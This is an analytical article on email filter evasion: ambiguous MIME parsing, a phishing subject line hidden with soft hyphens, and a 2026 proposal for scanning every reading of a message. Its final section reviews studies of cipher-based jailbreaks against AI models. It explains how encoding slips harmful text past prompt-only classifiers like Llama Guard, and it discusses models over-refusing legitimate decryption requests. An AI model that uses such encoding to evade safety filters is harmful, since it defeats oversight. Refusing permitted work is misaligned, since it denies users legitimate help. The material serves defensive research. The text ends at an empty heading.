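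By then the argument was about how much mail a blocking gateway would lose. Skoll took Corsaire to be saying that any MIME message might be ambiguous, so he wrote a detector of a few lines that answers "yes" to every message, and described it as "Certainly safe; hardly helpful." O'Neal replied that not every message is ambiguous, and that a gateway should discard only those that are. O'Neal was right on this point, because a program can count how often a field appears, and most messages will pass.

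O'Neal also had some evidence that such blocking would stop little legitimate mail. In all of Corsaire's tests, no standard mail program produced certain kinds of malformed message, although almost all of them would accept one. Skoll's warning about losing a significant fraction of email can also be true, since it concerned blocking every departure from the standard, however slight. SpamAssassin's developers found that some slight departures, such as overlong quoted-printable lines, were fairly common in legitimate mail. The sensible policy therefore depends on the kind of fault, but neither side published counts that would show which faults to block.

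### What rewriting does to ordinary mail

David Covin (2004), who worked at a brain-imaging centre in Massachusetts, wrote that Skoll's logic sounded convincing but that a gateway that systematically changes incoming messages "raises red flags". Crude obscenity filters that altered people's mail had already caused many problems, and he warned that a more sophisticated program might still interact strangely with the software at either end. Covin also pointed out that blocking malformed messages is secure too, so rewriting them could be more useful but was not the only safe policy.

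Skoll accepted the second point but thought rewriting was probably easier than detection. On the first, Skoll admitted having "run into some problems", which was why MIMEDefang left rewriting off by default. The program had been able to rewrite messages since February 2002. Since March 2004, its sample settings had included a warning that rewriting all mail would put load on the server and might break messages from "marginal software".

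The clearest problem with rewriting mail at a gateway was that it broke digital signatures. A digital signature lets the recipient check that nobody has changed a message since the sender signed it, and the usual email schemes check the encoded form. If a gateway rewrites =63at as cat, the recipient reads the same word, but the signature no longer matches. Borja Marcos raised this objection on Bugtraq, and *New MIME-tools release* (Skoll, 2004) gave MIMEDefang's users the same warning about S/MIME, a common system for signing and encrypting mail.

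Marcos (2004) saw no reason to keep malformed messages and wanted gateways to drop them. Greg Woods agreed, calling the delivery of "cleaned" messages a guaranteed way of failing catastrophically. His claim is too strong for the message with two encoding lines, because rewriting makes that message safe for any mail program that follows the standard. It fits the plain-text case better, since the gateway there treats a message as cleaned without having interpreted it correctly.

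MIMEDefang's *Changelog* supports Covin's point in a small way. In 2010 the developers changed the program so that it no longer marked parts of messages for display within the text by default, because this had caused "weird bugs" with calendar attachments in Outlook. In 2015 they fixed a fault in the step that turns a message of several parts into a single part where possible. The fault had broken DKIM, a system in which the sending organisation signs its mail. Both entries describe problems that a gateway caused in ordinary mail by changing its structure, and neither is about an attack.

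### Mail programs that ignore the standard

Wilson joined the discussion on 27 September and raised a problem with rewriting that could arise even with well-formed mail. Much software does not interpret MIME according to the standards, so a scanner has to allow for the ways the software actually misreads it. One example was the encoded attachment name, which is valid text inside quotation marks, so a gateway that rewrites messages into valid MIME should leave it unchanged. Another was Microsoft's mail programs, which ignored the plain text label and determined the data's type by examining its contents.

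Skoll replied that a rewriting gateway need not preserve dangerous behaviour. It could decode the encoded name and act on the result, or drop any attachment with a name in that form. Either would work, but only because the gateway's author already knows that some mail programs decode such names, which is the kind of common misreading Corsaire had told vendors to collect. Skoll conceded Wilson's general point, recommended rewriting in addition to other detection, and advised people to stop using mail programs that break the rules. Skoll's method therefore answers Corsaire's first objection for mail programs that follow the standard, but the standard alone can't guarantee coverage equivalence for those that don't.

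Skoll later recommended blocking messages with repeated fields, the example Corsaire had used to argue against rewriting. In January 2024, Skoll (2024) announced in *SECURITY* a new function in MIME-tools, the code library that MIMEDefang uses to read messages. The function reports whether any part of a message has more than one content type or transfer encoding, among other repetitions. Skoll considered such messages a security risk and advised that filters quarantine or reject them. Two months later, MITRE's *CVE-2024-28054* (2024) recorded that Amavis, another mail filter, could fail to check a message correctly for banned files when its header gave more than one boundary, the marker that separates a message's parts. Some mail programs read those messages differently from Amavis, partly because Amavis relied on MIME-tools.

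## A 2025 phishing subject line with invisible characters

Any standard decoder could read the subject line that Jan Kopriva published on 28 October 2025, so a gateway that blocks or rewrites malformed mail would have had little reason to act on it. But a keyword rule searching the decoded text for "Password" would have found nothing, although the recipient could see the word on the screen.

*A phishing with invisible characters in the subject line* (Kopriva, 2025) describes a phishing email that linked to a fake webmail login page. Phishing is a fraud in which an email imitates a trusted sender, usually to obtain a password. Kopriva is an incident handler at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports of attacks for the security training company SANS. The email's subject looked strange in Outlook's message list but appeared as "Your Password is About to Expire" once the message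 was open. The cause was the soft hyphen, a character that marks where a word may be divided at the end of a line.

### From header to text

The subject consisted of two encoded-words:

```
Subject: =?UTF-8?B?WcKtb3XCrXIgUMKtYXPCrXN3wq1vwq1yZCBpwq1zIEHCrWLCrW91dCA=?=
 =?UTF-8?B?dMKtbyBFwq14wq1wwq1pcsKtZQ==?=
```

Without the labels and delimiters, the first part has 56 characters of base64 and the second has 28. They decode to 41 and 19 bytes. This is the stretch that contains "Password", with the bytes in hexadecimal:

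```
base64   UMKt       YXPC       rXN3       wq1v       wq1y       ZCBp
bytes    50 C2 AD   61 73 C2   AD 73 77   C2 AD 6F   C2 AD 72   64 20 69
text     P  -       a  s  -       s  w    -     o    -     r    d     i
```

Each hyphen in the bottom row stands under the first of the two bytes that make up a soft hyphen.

The bytes still have to be converted to characters. The Unicode standard gives a number to every character in nearly all the world's writing systems, and UTF-8 is a way of writing those numbers as bytes. An ASCII letter takes one byte, so 50 is P. The soft hyphen, written U+00AD in Unicode, has the number 173 and takes two bytes, C2 and AD, which are 11000010 and 10101101 in binary. The 110 at the start of the first byte shows that the character takes two bytes, and the 10 at the start of the second marks a continuation. The remaining bits, 00010 and 101101, join to make 173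 in binary.

Finally, the mail reader joins the two parts and drops the line break between them. The space between "About" and "to" survives because the sender encoded it at the end of the first part. With a hyphen for each soft hyphen, the subject is:

```
Y-ou-r P-as-sw-o-rd i-s A-b-out t-o E-x-p-ir-e
```

The recipient sees 32 of these 46 characters, counting spaces. The other 14 are soft hyphens, placed irregularly in 14 of the 21 gaps between letters. Cyber Security News' *New Phishing Attack Using Invisible Characters Hidden in Subject Line* reported that the method turned "password" into "p-a-s-s-w-o-r-d". The article's copy of the header is missing the last 18 characters of the first part, but even that copy decodes to "P-as-sw-o-rd", with hyphens in only some of the gaps.

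Because of this mistake, a filter rule written from the news report could miss this subject line, which doesn't have a soft hyphen in every gap between letters. "Password" has seven such gaps, so there are 127 ways to add soft hyphens to it, even with at most one per gap.

Kopriva considered both the soft hyphens and the split into two encoded-words a clear attempt to get past filters. The soft hyphens are good evidence of that, since nobody needs to divide "is" or "to" at the end of a line. The split is much weaker evidence. A single encoded-word for this subject would have needed 92 characters, more than the 75 that Moore allows, so any correct encoder would have split it. The break also comes after "About", which leaves "Password" and "Expire" whole. A filter that decoded the parts separately would have missed only a phrase that crossed the break, such as "About to Expire".

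### Earlier cases, and what one message can show

Spammers had used soft hyphens for at least 15 years. In October 2010, Threatpost's *Spammers Using SHY Character to Hide Malicious URLs* relayed a report by the security company Symantec that spammers were putting them into web addresses. *An unusual "shy z-wasp" phishing* (Kopriva, January 2025) described a message with soft hyphens in most of its text and zero-width joiners, another invisible character, in its title. The name "z-wasp" comes from a 2018 case in which the security company Avanan found phishers using zero-width characters to get past Office 365's filters.

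The method was less familiar in subject lines, but it was not new there. Microsoft reported in August 2021 that attackers in several campaigns had broken up keywords "in an email body or subject line" with invisible characters. It named the soft hyphen and the word joiner (U+2060), which prevents a line break, and said that use of both had risen steadily. Kopriva found no other earlier mention of the method in subject lines, but described the search as a quick one.

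The message reached the handlers' own inbox, so it got through whatever filtering that mailbox had, which the October diary doesn't describe. Kopriva reports no test against other filters and no comparison with a copy that lacked the soft hyphens. A filter might have let the plain version through as well, because real IT departments also warn people about expiring passwords, and a filter that adds up points, like SpamAssassin, rarely marks a message as spam for one phrase. Kopriva described one message and gave no number of recipients or victims, although Cyber Security News wrote of a "campaign".

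### Why decoding is not enough

A keyword rule for "Password" matches only if the P is followed directly by an a. In the decoded subject, the character after P is U+00AD, a soft hyphen, so the match fails. The decoding is correct, since the soft hyphen is part of the text. SpamAssassin folds runs of white space into single spaces before it applies its body rules, but this folding would not remove the soft hyphen, because Unicode classes it as a format character, not as a space.

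Statistical filters can have the same problem. Microsoft notes that a security product may treat a word with extra characters as different from the original word. A Bayesian classifier trained on how often "password" occurs in spam has no data on P-as-sw-o-rd unless that exact form or its fragments also appeared in its training data.

Mail programs are right to hide a soft hyphen in the middle of a line. The Unicode Consortium, which publishes the standard, gives it no visible form there, so "therapist" with a soft hyphen after "ther" should look like plain "therapist". A hyphen may appear only where the line breaks. Microsoft's report demonstrates this with a heading whose soft hyphens stay hidden until someone narrows the window. Kopriva's colleague Ullrich (2025) faulted many mail programs for hiding the character, telling listeners in *SANS Stormcast Wednesday, October 29th, 2025* that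 it should still appear as a hyphen. Since hiding it is normal behaviour, filter makers can't expect mail programs to change, and coverage equivalence requires the filter to ignore it too.

Removing invisible characters once, before any rule runs, is simpler than accounting for them in each rule. A rule writer could cover all the variants of "password" in one pattern by allowing an optional soft hyphen between each pair of adjacent letters, but every word in every rule would need the same change, and the patterns would also have to allow for the word joiner and the other invisible characters.

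A filter has to decode bytes into characters before it removes the invisible ones. The soft hyphen is the byte pair C2 AD in UTF-8 but the single byte AD in ISO-8859-1, so a filter that deletes only C2 AD will miss it in ISO-8859-1 text. Deleting every AD byte is worse, because it would corrupt other UTF-8 characters, such as the í (C3 AD) in the Spanish word "aquí".

### NFKC and NFKC_Casefold

Unicode's best-known normalisation function for loose matching, Normalization Form KC (NFKC), doesn't solve this problem. NFKC replaces variant forms of characters with their ordinary equivalents and puts letters and accents into a standard combination. It turns the single character ﬁ into the letters f and i, and a superscript 5 into a plain 5 (Whistler, 2026, *Unicode Normalization Forms*). It would also turn "Password" written in the wide letters of East Asian typography into ordinary letters.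 But the soft hyphen isn't a variant of any other character, so NFKC leaves it in place.

A different function, toNFKC_Casefold, does remove it. The Unicode Consortium defines this as a mapping that removes differences of case, replaces variant forms, and deletes every character with the property Default_Ignorable_Code_Point. A last step puts the result into a standard form again. The property covers characters that a program should show as nothing if it doesn't support them, including the soft hyphen, the word joiner and the zero-width joiner. Applied to the decoded subject, the two functions give:

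```
NFKC             Y-ou-r P-as-sw-o-rd i-s A-b-out t-o E-x-p-ir-e
NFKC_Casefold    your password is about to expire
```

At least one programmer has confused the similarly named operations. In 2016 someone using the name Daurnimator reported a fault in libunistring, a free library for handling Unicode text. Daurnimator had used it to fold case and apply NFKC to the bytes C2 AD, and expected an empty result but got the same bytes back. Haible (2024), in *Incorrect NFKC case folding*, replied that the expected result belonged to toNFKC_Casefold, which differs from folding case and then applying NFKC. A filter author could easily make the same mistake and would not notice it in tests with wide letters or ligatures, which both methods handle.

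### Languages that need invisible characters

Haible also pointed out that the Unicode Consortium designed toNFKC_Casefold for comparing identifiers, such as user names and the names of variables in a program. Email is ordinary prose, where some of the characters the function deletes have meaning.

Removing a soft hyphen loses only a hint about where to divide a word. Removing the two joining controls is more serious. In scripts whose letters connect or merge, the zero-width joiner signals a connected form and the zero-width non-joiner prevents one. Hadley and Pournader (2026), in *Unicode Security Mechanisms*, give a Persian word that means "a letter" with a non-joiner and "names of" without it. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelled without its non-joiner. In the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka, deleting the joiner changes the shape of "Sri" in a way they call unacceptable. Many emoji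 also depend on joiners.

NFKC's replacements can also change a text's meaning. For example, replacing a superscript 5 with a plain 5 turns 2⁵ into 25. Whistler warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text".

These are strong reasons not to change the message that the recipient gets, but weaker reasons not to normalise a separate copy for the filter to search. *Unicode Identifiers and Syntax* (Davis and Leroy, 2025) describes this arrangement for identifiers, where a program displays what the user typed but compares a normalised version. A mail filter that works this way delivers the Persian word intact and doesn't break a digital signature, whereas a gateway that rewrites messages may. However, a rule for "names of" would also match "a letter", which could raise the false-positive rate for Persian mail.

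A filter could reduce that problem by checking the neighbouring letters. Hadley and Pournader list the contexts in which identifiers may need the joining controls, such as a non-joiner between two Arabic letters that would otherwise connect. A joiner normally has no such purpose between the Latin letters of "password", so a filter could delete it there and keep it in Persian.

The number of deleted characters is also useful evidence. Ullrich, who once tried filtering every message with a UTF-8 encoded subject, says such subjects are very common, so the encoding alone is not useful evidence. Fourteen soft hyphens in six short English words are far more suspicious. They might still come from careless software, which is a reason to add points to the message's score instead of blocking it outright. Microsoft similarly weights its alerts so that several suspicious techniques together trigger a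 response.

Nobody can supply a complete list of characters to delete. The Unicode Consortium recommends that searches ignore most format characters, but says its character properties can't produce one exact list because searches differ too much in purpose. The set that toNFKC_Casefold deletes may also change between versions of the standard. That set is based on how programs should display characters they don't support, which may differ from what a particular mail program shows. Outlook displayed Kopriva's subject differently in its message list and in the open message, so a filter maker would have to check more than one view even within one program.

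Filters can't detect all disguised text with such a list. Davis and Leroy warn that look-alike letters remain a problem after a program has excluded the ignorable characters. NFKC_Casefold, for example, leaves a Cyrillic а in "password" unchanged. Senders can also break up keywords in a message body with letters set to a font size of zero, as Microsoft found in a fake voicemail notice in July 2021. These are ordinary letters, so a filter has to use the HTML to determine that the mail program won't display them.

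## A 2026 proposal to scan every reading of an ambiguous message

Standard decoders all turn Kopriva's subject line into the same characters, but they can read many of the malformed messages in Corsaire's advisories differently. This is why Corsaire and Skoll argued in 2004 over whether a gateway should block such messages or rewrite them. In March 2026, Jianjun Chen of Tsinghua University proposed that the gateway instead read the message in more than one way and scan every attachment that any of the readings produces.

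Chen (2026) made this proposal in *Defensive Handling of MIME Parsing Ambiguities in Email Delivery*. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working document for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the email standards. It is an individual draft, and Chen marked it as having no IETF consensus. Internet-Drafts expire after six months at most. This one expired on 13 September 2026, and no successor seems to have appeared. Chen writes the instructions as a standard would, with MUST and SHOULD in capitals, but nobody is required to follow them.

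### Twenty years after Corsaire

According to Black Hat Asia's *Inbox Invasion* (2025), a 2024 study that Chen also co-wrote found evasion methods that affected all 16 attachment detectors and all 7 mail programs it tested.

In the same year, a flaw in Exim, a mail server program, became public. *CVE-2024-39929 Detail* (2024), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), reports that versions up to 4.97.1 misread some attachment names written in RFC 2231 notation. An attacker could therefore get a program past a rule that blocks attachments by file extension. Corsaire's eighth advisory, published two decades earlier, was about RFC 2231.

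Exim runs on about 74% of the mail servers visible on the internet, according to *Vulnerability in Exim MTA Could Allow Malicious Email Attachments Past Filters* (2024) by Censys, a company that surveys internet-connected machines. On 10 July 2024, Censys counted 1,567,109 servers with a possibly affected version and 82 with the corrected one, 4.98. The low count of corrected servers means little, because the database had published the flaw only six days before. The count of possibly affected servers overstates the danger, since the flaw matters only where operators block attachments by name. Censys knew of no attacks that used the flaw, although demonstration code was public.

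In *Email Smuggling with Differential Fuzzing of MIME Parsers*, Andarzian, Meyers and Poll tested how often disagreements between parsers can do harm. They fed large numbers of generated messages to four open-source programs: the mail server Postfix, SpamAssassin, the virus scanner ClamAV and the mail program Evolution. They traced the differences in the results to 15 causes. They then tried to exploit these against a working mail system, using harmless test strings that the filters are designed to flag. Three of the 15 got the string past SpamAssassin, one of them only when the recipient used Evolution. None demonstrably worked against ClamAV, though the test strings were unsuitable for three of the cases.

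So most of the disagreements were harmless in that set-up, but finding out which ones required experiments, and the answer depended partly on the recipient's mail program. Evolution and Thunderbird read some of the messages differently, so a filter that copied one exactly would still misread some messages sent to users of the other.

### Coverage equivalence

Chen's central rule is coverage equivalence: the scanner's view of a message must be no narrower than the mail program's. Chen defines an "attachment view" as the set of byte sequences that one way of parsing a message would offer the user as attachments or other downloads. If the mail programs in use have the views V₁ to Vₙ, and the gateway scans the set S, the rule is:

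```
S ⊇ V₁ ∪ V₂ ∪ ... ∪ Vₙ
```

"Equivalence" is a loose name for this rule, because S must include every object that a mail program might show but may also include objects that none would show. Scanning the extra objects wastes some time and may cause a false alarm, whereas omitting an object that a mail program does show may expose a user to a virus. If the gateway cannot meet the rule with sufficient confidence, it must reject, quarantine or clean the message.

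The rule covers only mail programs that the organisation supports, and only attachments that those programs could "plausibly" expose. A company that gives all its staff the same mail program can test that program. An internet provider whose customers choose their own has many more programs to consider, and will probably have to guess about some of them.

The definition of a view also leaves out attachment names, since a view consists only of bytes. In a case like Exim's, the gateway and the mail program can decode an attachment to the same bytes but read different names for it. A gateway could then satisfy the definition and still apply its name rule to the wrong name, although a virus scanner would at least have read the right contents. Chen evidently cares about names, since the draft's list of faults includes encoded-words in them, but RFC 2231 is not among the five standards Chen uses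 as the basis for the strict parser.

The definition also excludes the text that the recipient reads, which most phishing relies on. Chen doesn't try to solve the problem of judging content that parsers interpret the same way, so a scanner built to this draft could still miss "Password" in Kopriva's message.

### From structural check to report

The gateway first checks the message for structural faults that tend to make parsers interpret it differently, such as two content-type lines whose values don't match, and rates how serious each fault is.

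The strict parse comes next and follows the mail standards. Freed and Borenstein require base64 decoders to skip stray characters, so even a strict mail parser must skip them. Chen forbids a scanner to stop decoding earlier than the standard allows if it would then decode less than a correct mail program does. SpamAssassin's bug 2453 would have broken this rule.

The third step, the compatible parse, imitates how common mail programs handle faulty messages. Chen wants its behaviour to be based on observation and testing, and says it must not report attachments that no real program would show. SpamAssassin's developers imitated Outlook Express for the same reason, but they built the imitation into their only parser, which must produce a single reading, while Chen's gateway keeps both readings.

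The gateway then forms the union of everything that either parser extracted. Suppose the two parsers disagree about a message from a canteen:

```
strict parse       menu.txt   "Soup"

compatible parse   menu.txt   "Soup and bread"
                   map.txt    "Turn left"

union              "Soup"
                   "Soup and bread"
                   "Turn left"
```

Both parsers find a file called menu.txt, but with different contents, so the union has three objects. A gateway that merged files by name would keep one menu.txt and lose the other.

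In the fifth step, the gateway scans each of the three objects as it would any attachment. It checks for viruses, applies content rules, unpacks archives and sandboxes files (opens them in isolation to watch what they do). If the organisation forbids the word "bread", the scan finds it in the second object, which the strict parser never extracted.

In the sixth step, the filter rejects the whole message if any object is forbidden, unless local policy is to replace that object with something safe and record the change. If all three objects are clean, the message still counts as ambiguous, because the union differs from the strict view. Local policy may allow delivery, but Chen's default is to quarantine the message or otherwise restrict it.

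That default holds a message even when the scan is clean, which makes sense because the message may have readings that neither parser produced. A message with two independent faults, each of which programs read in two ways, has four possible readings, and two parsers cover at most two of them. With ten such faults there are 1,024 readings. A phone's mail program might handle one fault as the strict parser does and another as the compatible parser does, and show an object that is missing from the union. Quarantine still protects the user, because the two parsers have already disagreed. An operator who switches to delivering everything that scans clean loses this protection and has to rely on the compatible parser being a good imitation.

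Neither the union nor the quarantine helps if the gateway's two parsers agree but the user's mail program reads the message differently. The structural check may catch such a message. Chen also recommends keeping a collection of malformed messages and regularly comparing the gateway's results on them with those of the mail programs in use.

In *Advice for Safe Handling of Malformed Messages*, Kucherawy, Shapiro and Freed (2014) had already suggested that a thorough scanner decode faulty base64 in each of the known ways and scan every result. Their advice did have IETF consensus. Chen doesn't cite it, but extends the same method from base64 to the structure of the whole message.

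The last step is optional. The gateway can add a header line that tells other programs in the same organisation what it found. For the canteen message, if the cause was faulty base64, it might read:

```
MIME-Ambiguity-Results: mail.example.org;
  result=ambiguous; policy=quarantine;
  anomaly=invalid-b64-char
```

A sender could forge such a line to show a passing result, so programs must ignore any copy that comes from outside. Kucherawy and colleagues were more wary of private header lines. They warned that the mere presence of one can affect a program that doesn't know what it means, and considered a separate channel "always preferable".

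### Fatal and ambiguous faults

The gateway has to classify each fault from the structural check as fatal or ambiguous. A fatal fault means that nobody can trust the message to have a single safe interpretation, so the gateway must reject or quarantine it. With an ambiguous fault the message may still be usable, but only after union scanning. Chen names six classes of fault as a minimum shared vocabulary, and recommends treating the worst forms of three of them as fatal:

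| Code | Fault | Fatal by default |
|---|---|---|
| dup-content-type | Repeated or conflicting content types that could change how the message divides into parts | If they conflict directly |
| nul-in-header | A zero byte or similar control character in a MIME header line | If it is a zero byte |
| empty-boundary | A missing, empty or invalid marker between parts | If it is empty |
| invalid-b64-char | Base64 faults that programs decode differently | Operator decides |
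| qp-broken-softbreak | A damaged line break in quoted-printable text | Operator decides |
| encoded-word-in-parameter | An encoded-word where the standard forbids it, such as in an attachment's name | Operator decides |

Direct conflicts count as fatal because a strict parser may have no correct way to resolve them. In the notice reproduced in FreeBSD's *amavisd-new -- multipart boundary confusion* (2024), the Amavis project found nothing in the MIME standards about which of two conflicting boundary markers a parser should use, and concluded that there was "no canonical choice". Like O'Neal, Chen holds these messages back. Chen also advises against speculative rewriting because it can change what a message contains. Kucherawy and colleagues had earlier warned that a program that "fixes" a message can also prevent the next filter from recognising the harmful part.

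The vocabulary lacks codes for some of the problems the structural check covers. It has none for badly folded header lines or an unclear division between header and body. The check also covers any structural header field that appears twice, but the code for repetition mentions only content types, so a second transfer-encoding line has no code of its own. Operators can make up local codes, which should work well enough because the report never needs to leave the organisation.

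### Limits and the price of computing

Running a second parser and scanning more objects takes more computing, and a hostile sender can deliberately increase the work. Chen requires limits on message size, the number of extracted objects, the nesting depth of message parts, the unpacking of nested archives, decoded output size and processing time. If a message exceeds any limit, the gateway must fail closed and not deliver it. Otherwise, an attacker could get a message past the gateway by exceeding a limit.

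Chen suggests no values for these limits. A low limit will hold back some legitimate mail, such as a long chain of emails forwarded as attachments to one another, while a high limit protects the gateway less. The limits also apply to each message separately, so if a gateway allows ten seconds of processor time per message, a thousand hostile messages can still use nearly three hours. Failing closed keeps uninspected files away from users during such an attack, but it may delay ordinary mail.

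Ordinary mail probably needs little extra processing. When both parsers extract the same objects, the gateway has to parse the message twice but scan each object only once. Chen gives no measurements to confirm this.

Adding parsers also exposes more code to hostile mail, a risk that Chen doesn't discuss. In their tests, Andarzian and colleagues found many memory-corruption bugs in Postfix, ClamAV and Evolution. Such bugs can crash a program and sometimes let an attacker take it over.

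The proposal also raises privacy concerns. The gateway may extract and store material that the recipient's own mail program would never have shown, and quarantine can expose private messages to administrators. Chen asks operators to review how long they keep this material and who can see it. Chen also wants the report header to omit detailed identifiers derived from the content, because the recipient may forward the message, header included, outside the organisation.

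### Rollout and lost mail

Chen advises operators to introduce the checks in four stages. In the first, the gateway only logs the faults it finds. In the second, it also reports them to other systems in the organisation. In the third, it starts to quarantine messages that have fatal faults or on which the two parsers disagree. In the fourth, it also rejects some messages during delivery, but only for faults that have proved to be reliable signs of trouble, with few false alarms.

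In the first two stages, a gateway still delivers messages that it must reject or quarantine under Chen's own rule, but the operator learns how often each fault occurs in the organisation's real mail. Chen doesn't supply any such counts. If even one message in a thousand were ambiguous at a company that receives 100,000 a day, staff would have 100 held messages to review each day.

Kucherawy and colleagues gave more weight to this loss. They wrote that decades of experience often favoured some tolerance over rejection, and that strict receivers lose harmless mail from senders who merely misunderstood the syntax. They also conceded that attackers had begun to exploit the tolerance. Rejecting a message during delivery at least gives the sending server an error code, so a legitimate sender can learn that the message failed. However, Kucherawy and colleagues doubted that many users would understand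 the resulting notice.

Amavis, the filter in MITRE's 2024 record of conflicting boundaries, already has a category for ambiguous mail, and mail that appears legitimate can end up in it. On the Amavis mailing list, Tait (2025), in *What does "UNCHECKED" really mean?*, reported that every email one user received from a particular company was logged as UNCHECKED. The example in the post had passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC, the three usual checks on where a message comes from, and its spam score was -2.4, against a local threshold of 6.31. The messages were marked UNCHECKED because some of their parts had more than one transfer-encoding line.

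Damian (2025) replied in the same thread that Amavis by default delivers and flags such messages, although the documentation for its parsing library, MIME-tools, advises against delivering them. A flagged message may still have been scanned for viruses. According to Damian, Amavis treats the message as a whole as unchecked because it may extract different file names than the recipient's mail program does.

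Under Chen's defaults, the gateway would have quarantined or rejected every one of this company's messages if the repeated lines gave different encodings, because that fault would be fatal. If the lines gave the same encoding, both parsers would probably extract the same files, and the gateway could deliver the messages after a clean scan. Skoll's function in MIME-tools flags a repeated line in either case.

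## How AI models and their filters handled ciphered requests in a 2025 evaluation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) found that AI models' safety training covered plain language better than encoded text. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) measured what five models did with harmful text in cipher and whether add-on filters could tell it from harmless text.

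The evaluation used 278 texts: 100 harmful instructions, the opening lines of 100 harmful answers, and 78 harmless texts such as headlines, quotations and medical sentences. Encoding or encrypting each text with nine methods produced 2,502 samples. The methods ranged from simple letter substitutions and encodings to modern encryption, but did not include base64. Each prompt contained a request to decrypt the text and one solved example of each method. The models were never asked to carry out the decrypted instructions, so the results don't show how often they would have helped with them.

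### Two measures of safety

Decrypting a harmful question is different from decrypting a harmful answer. Suppose a company forbids its chatbot to give out bread recipes. If a user asks it to decrypt a ciphered version of "How do I bake bread?", the correct output is that question, which contains no recipe. If the ciphered text is a recipe, the correct output is what the company forbids. A model that refuses whenever it detects the word "bake" in an instruction can still write out a recipe that doesn't contain the word. A model that checks only its own output can decrypt the question but refuse to write out the recipe.

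Maskey and colleagues therefore measured two gaps:

```
instruction refusal  =  accuracy on harmless texts
                        - accuracy on harmful instructions

generation safety    =  accuracy on harmless texts
                        - accuracy on harmful answers
```

A model that reads a cipher well but refuses to decrypt harmful text in it will have a large first gap. The paper is inconsistent about whether this is good. It introduces instruction refusal as a kind of safety, but then counts it as over-refusal because the user asked only for a decryption. The paper judges the defences by the second standard, under which the ideal model has a small first gap and a large second one.

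### Results for the five models

No model could read texts encrypted with the five harder methods, so the comparison covers the four easiest. These hardly count as encryption, since three have no key and the fourth has at most 26 possible keys. Every model still failed on one of the four, an encoding that makes a text about eight times longer in tokens (the chunks in which a model processes text). The table gives the share of texts each model decrypted perfectly, averaged over the four methods.

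| Model | Harmless texts | Harmful instructions | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71% | 46% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 42% | 47% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 19% | 18% |
| Mistral Large | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Claude had the largest gaps between decrypting harmless and harmful texts. On the three methods it could read, it scored about 34 points lower on harmful instructions than on harmless texts. GPT-4o decrypted harmful answers almost as well as harmless texts. The small gaps for Mistral Large and Gemini don't measure their safety, because these models could hardly read even the harmless texts.

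These gaps can reflect mistakes as well as refusals, because a single wrong letter loses a perfect score and the harmless texts differed from the harmful ones in length and style. The paper's character-by-character similarity scores help separate the two, since a refusal shares little with the correct text while a misspelled decryption still matches most of it. On one letter substitution, Claude's perfect decryptions fell from 99% for harmless texts to 64% for harmful instructions, and its similarity score fell from 1.00 to 0.70, which is roughly what would happen if it refused a third of the instructions outright. On the same cipher, GPT-4o mini's perfect decryptions fell from 58% to 30%, but its similarity score fell only from 0.93 to 0.92, so most of the drop in perfect decryptions must come from small mistakes.

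Maskey and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness in the second measure. The harmful answers GPT-4o decrypted were only short opening lines, so the results don't show that it would have decrypted a full set of dangerous instructions.

### Filters that examine the prompt

Maskey and colleagues tested the defences on GPT-4o alone, again with the four easy methods:

| Defence | Harmless texts | Harmful instructions | Harmful answers |
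|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 42% | 47% |
| Perplexity filter | 26% | 23% | 24% |
| Re-tokenisation | 32% | 23% | 48% |
| Llama Guard, prompt only | 48% | 41% | 48% |
| Self-examination | 48% | 6% | 2% |
| Llama Guard, prompt and answer | 49% | 5% | 12% |

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to choosing each token from 20 equally likely ones. Maskey and colleagues calculated it with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and set the threshold at the highest value they had observed for legitimate decryption instructions.

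The filter cut GPT-4o's perfect decryptions by almost half for harmless texts and by about the same proportion for harmful ones. It could not tell the two apart because a recipe and a threat look equally improbable once a cipher has scrambled their letters. The effect also varied with the encoding method. Under one letter substitution, perfect decryptions of harmless texts fell from 90% to 10%. Under an encoding that uses only a few symbols, nearly all texts passed the filter, harmful or not, probably because GPT-2 can easily predict a long run of the same few symbols.

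Re-tokenisation randomly splits some of the prompt's tokens into smaller pieces, without judging the prompt, to try to break up patterns on which an attack depends. In this evaluation, it made GPT-4o worse at decrypting harmless texts and harmful instructions, but not harmful answers. Maskey and colleagues write that it "counterproductively facilitates harmful response generation". Their figures support a milder criticism, that it hindered ordinary use without making GPT-4o worse at decrypting harmful answers. GPT-4o decrypted 47% of those answers without the defence and 48% with it.

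The evaluation used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, in a version built on a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters. When it checked only the prompt, the results changed almost not at all. This is the same failure of coverage equivalence that occurs when a spam filter searches base64 text without decoding it.

In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested two newer classifiers of this kind, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. Neither blocked more than 2% of harmful prompts written in true ciphers. An operator could add a decoder before the filter. Maskey and colleagues suggest training a small filter to read ciphers using the main model's decryptions.

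### Filters that examine the answer

Only two defences separated harmful from harmless text, stopping most harmful decryptions and leaving harmless ones intact. One was self-examination, which means asking the model, after it has written an answer, whether the answer contains anything harmful. The other was the version of Llama Guard that read the answer as well as the prompt. GPT-4o had already decoded the text by then, so the filter received plain language.

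They worked less well where GPT-4o decoded badly. On the letter substitution that was hardest for it to read, self-examination barely changed its score for harmful instructions. A garbled sentence may not look harmful, even if a person could guess what it meant.

The paper concludes that both defences rejected legitimate encrypted queries, by which it means requests to decrypt harmful-sounding instructions, not ciphered text in general. Self-examination checks only the output, and a decrypted question about making a weapon sounds harmful whatever the reason for decrypting it. Llama Guard also received the prompt, but was no better at recognising that the task was only to decrypt.

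Whether these refusals were mistakes depends on what counts as the task. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), which follows Maskey and colleagues' approach, treats decryption as a legitimate task, like translation, even when the text sounds dangerous. The argument is fairly strong when the ciphered text is only a question. Decrypting it doesn't show the user how to do harm, and a follow-up request for the answer would be in plain language, which safety training covers best. The argument is much weaker when the text is a set of instructions, because the decrypted version may be all the user needs to do harm.

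### What it costs to refuse encoded text

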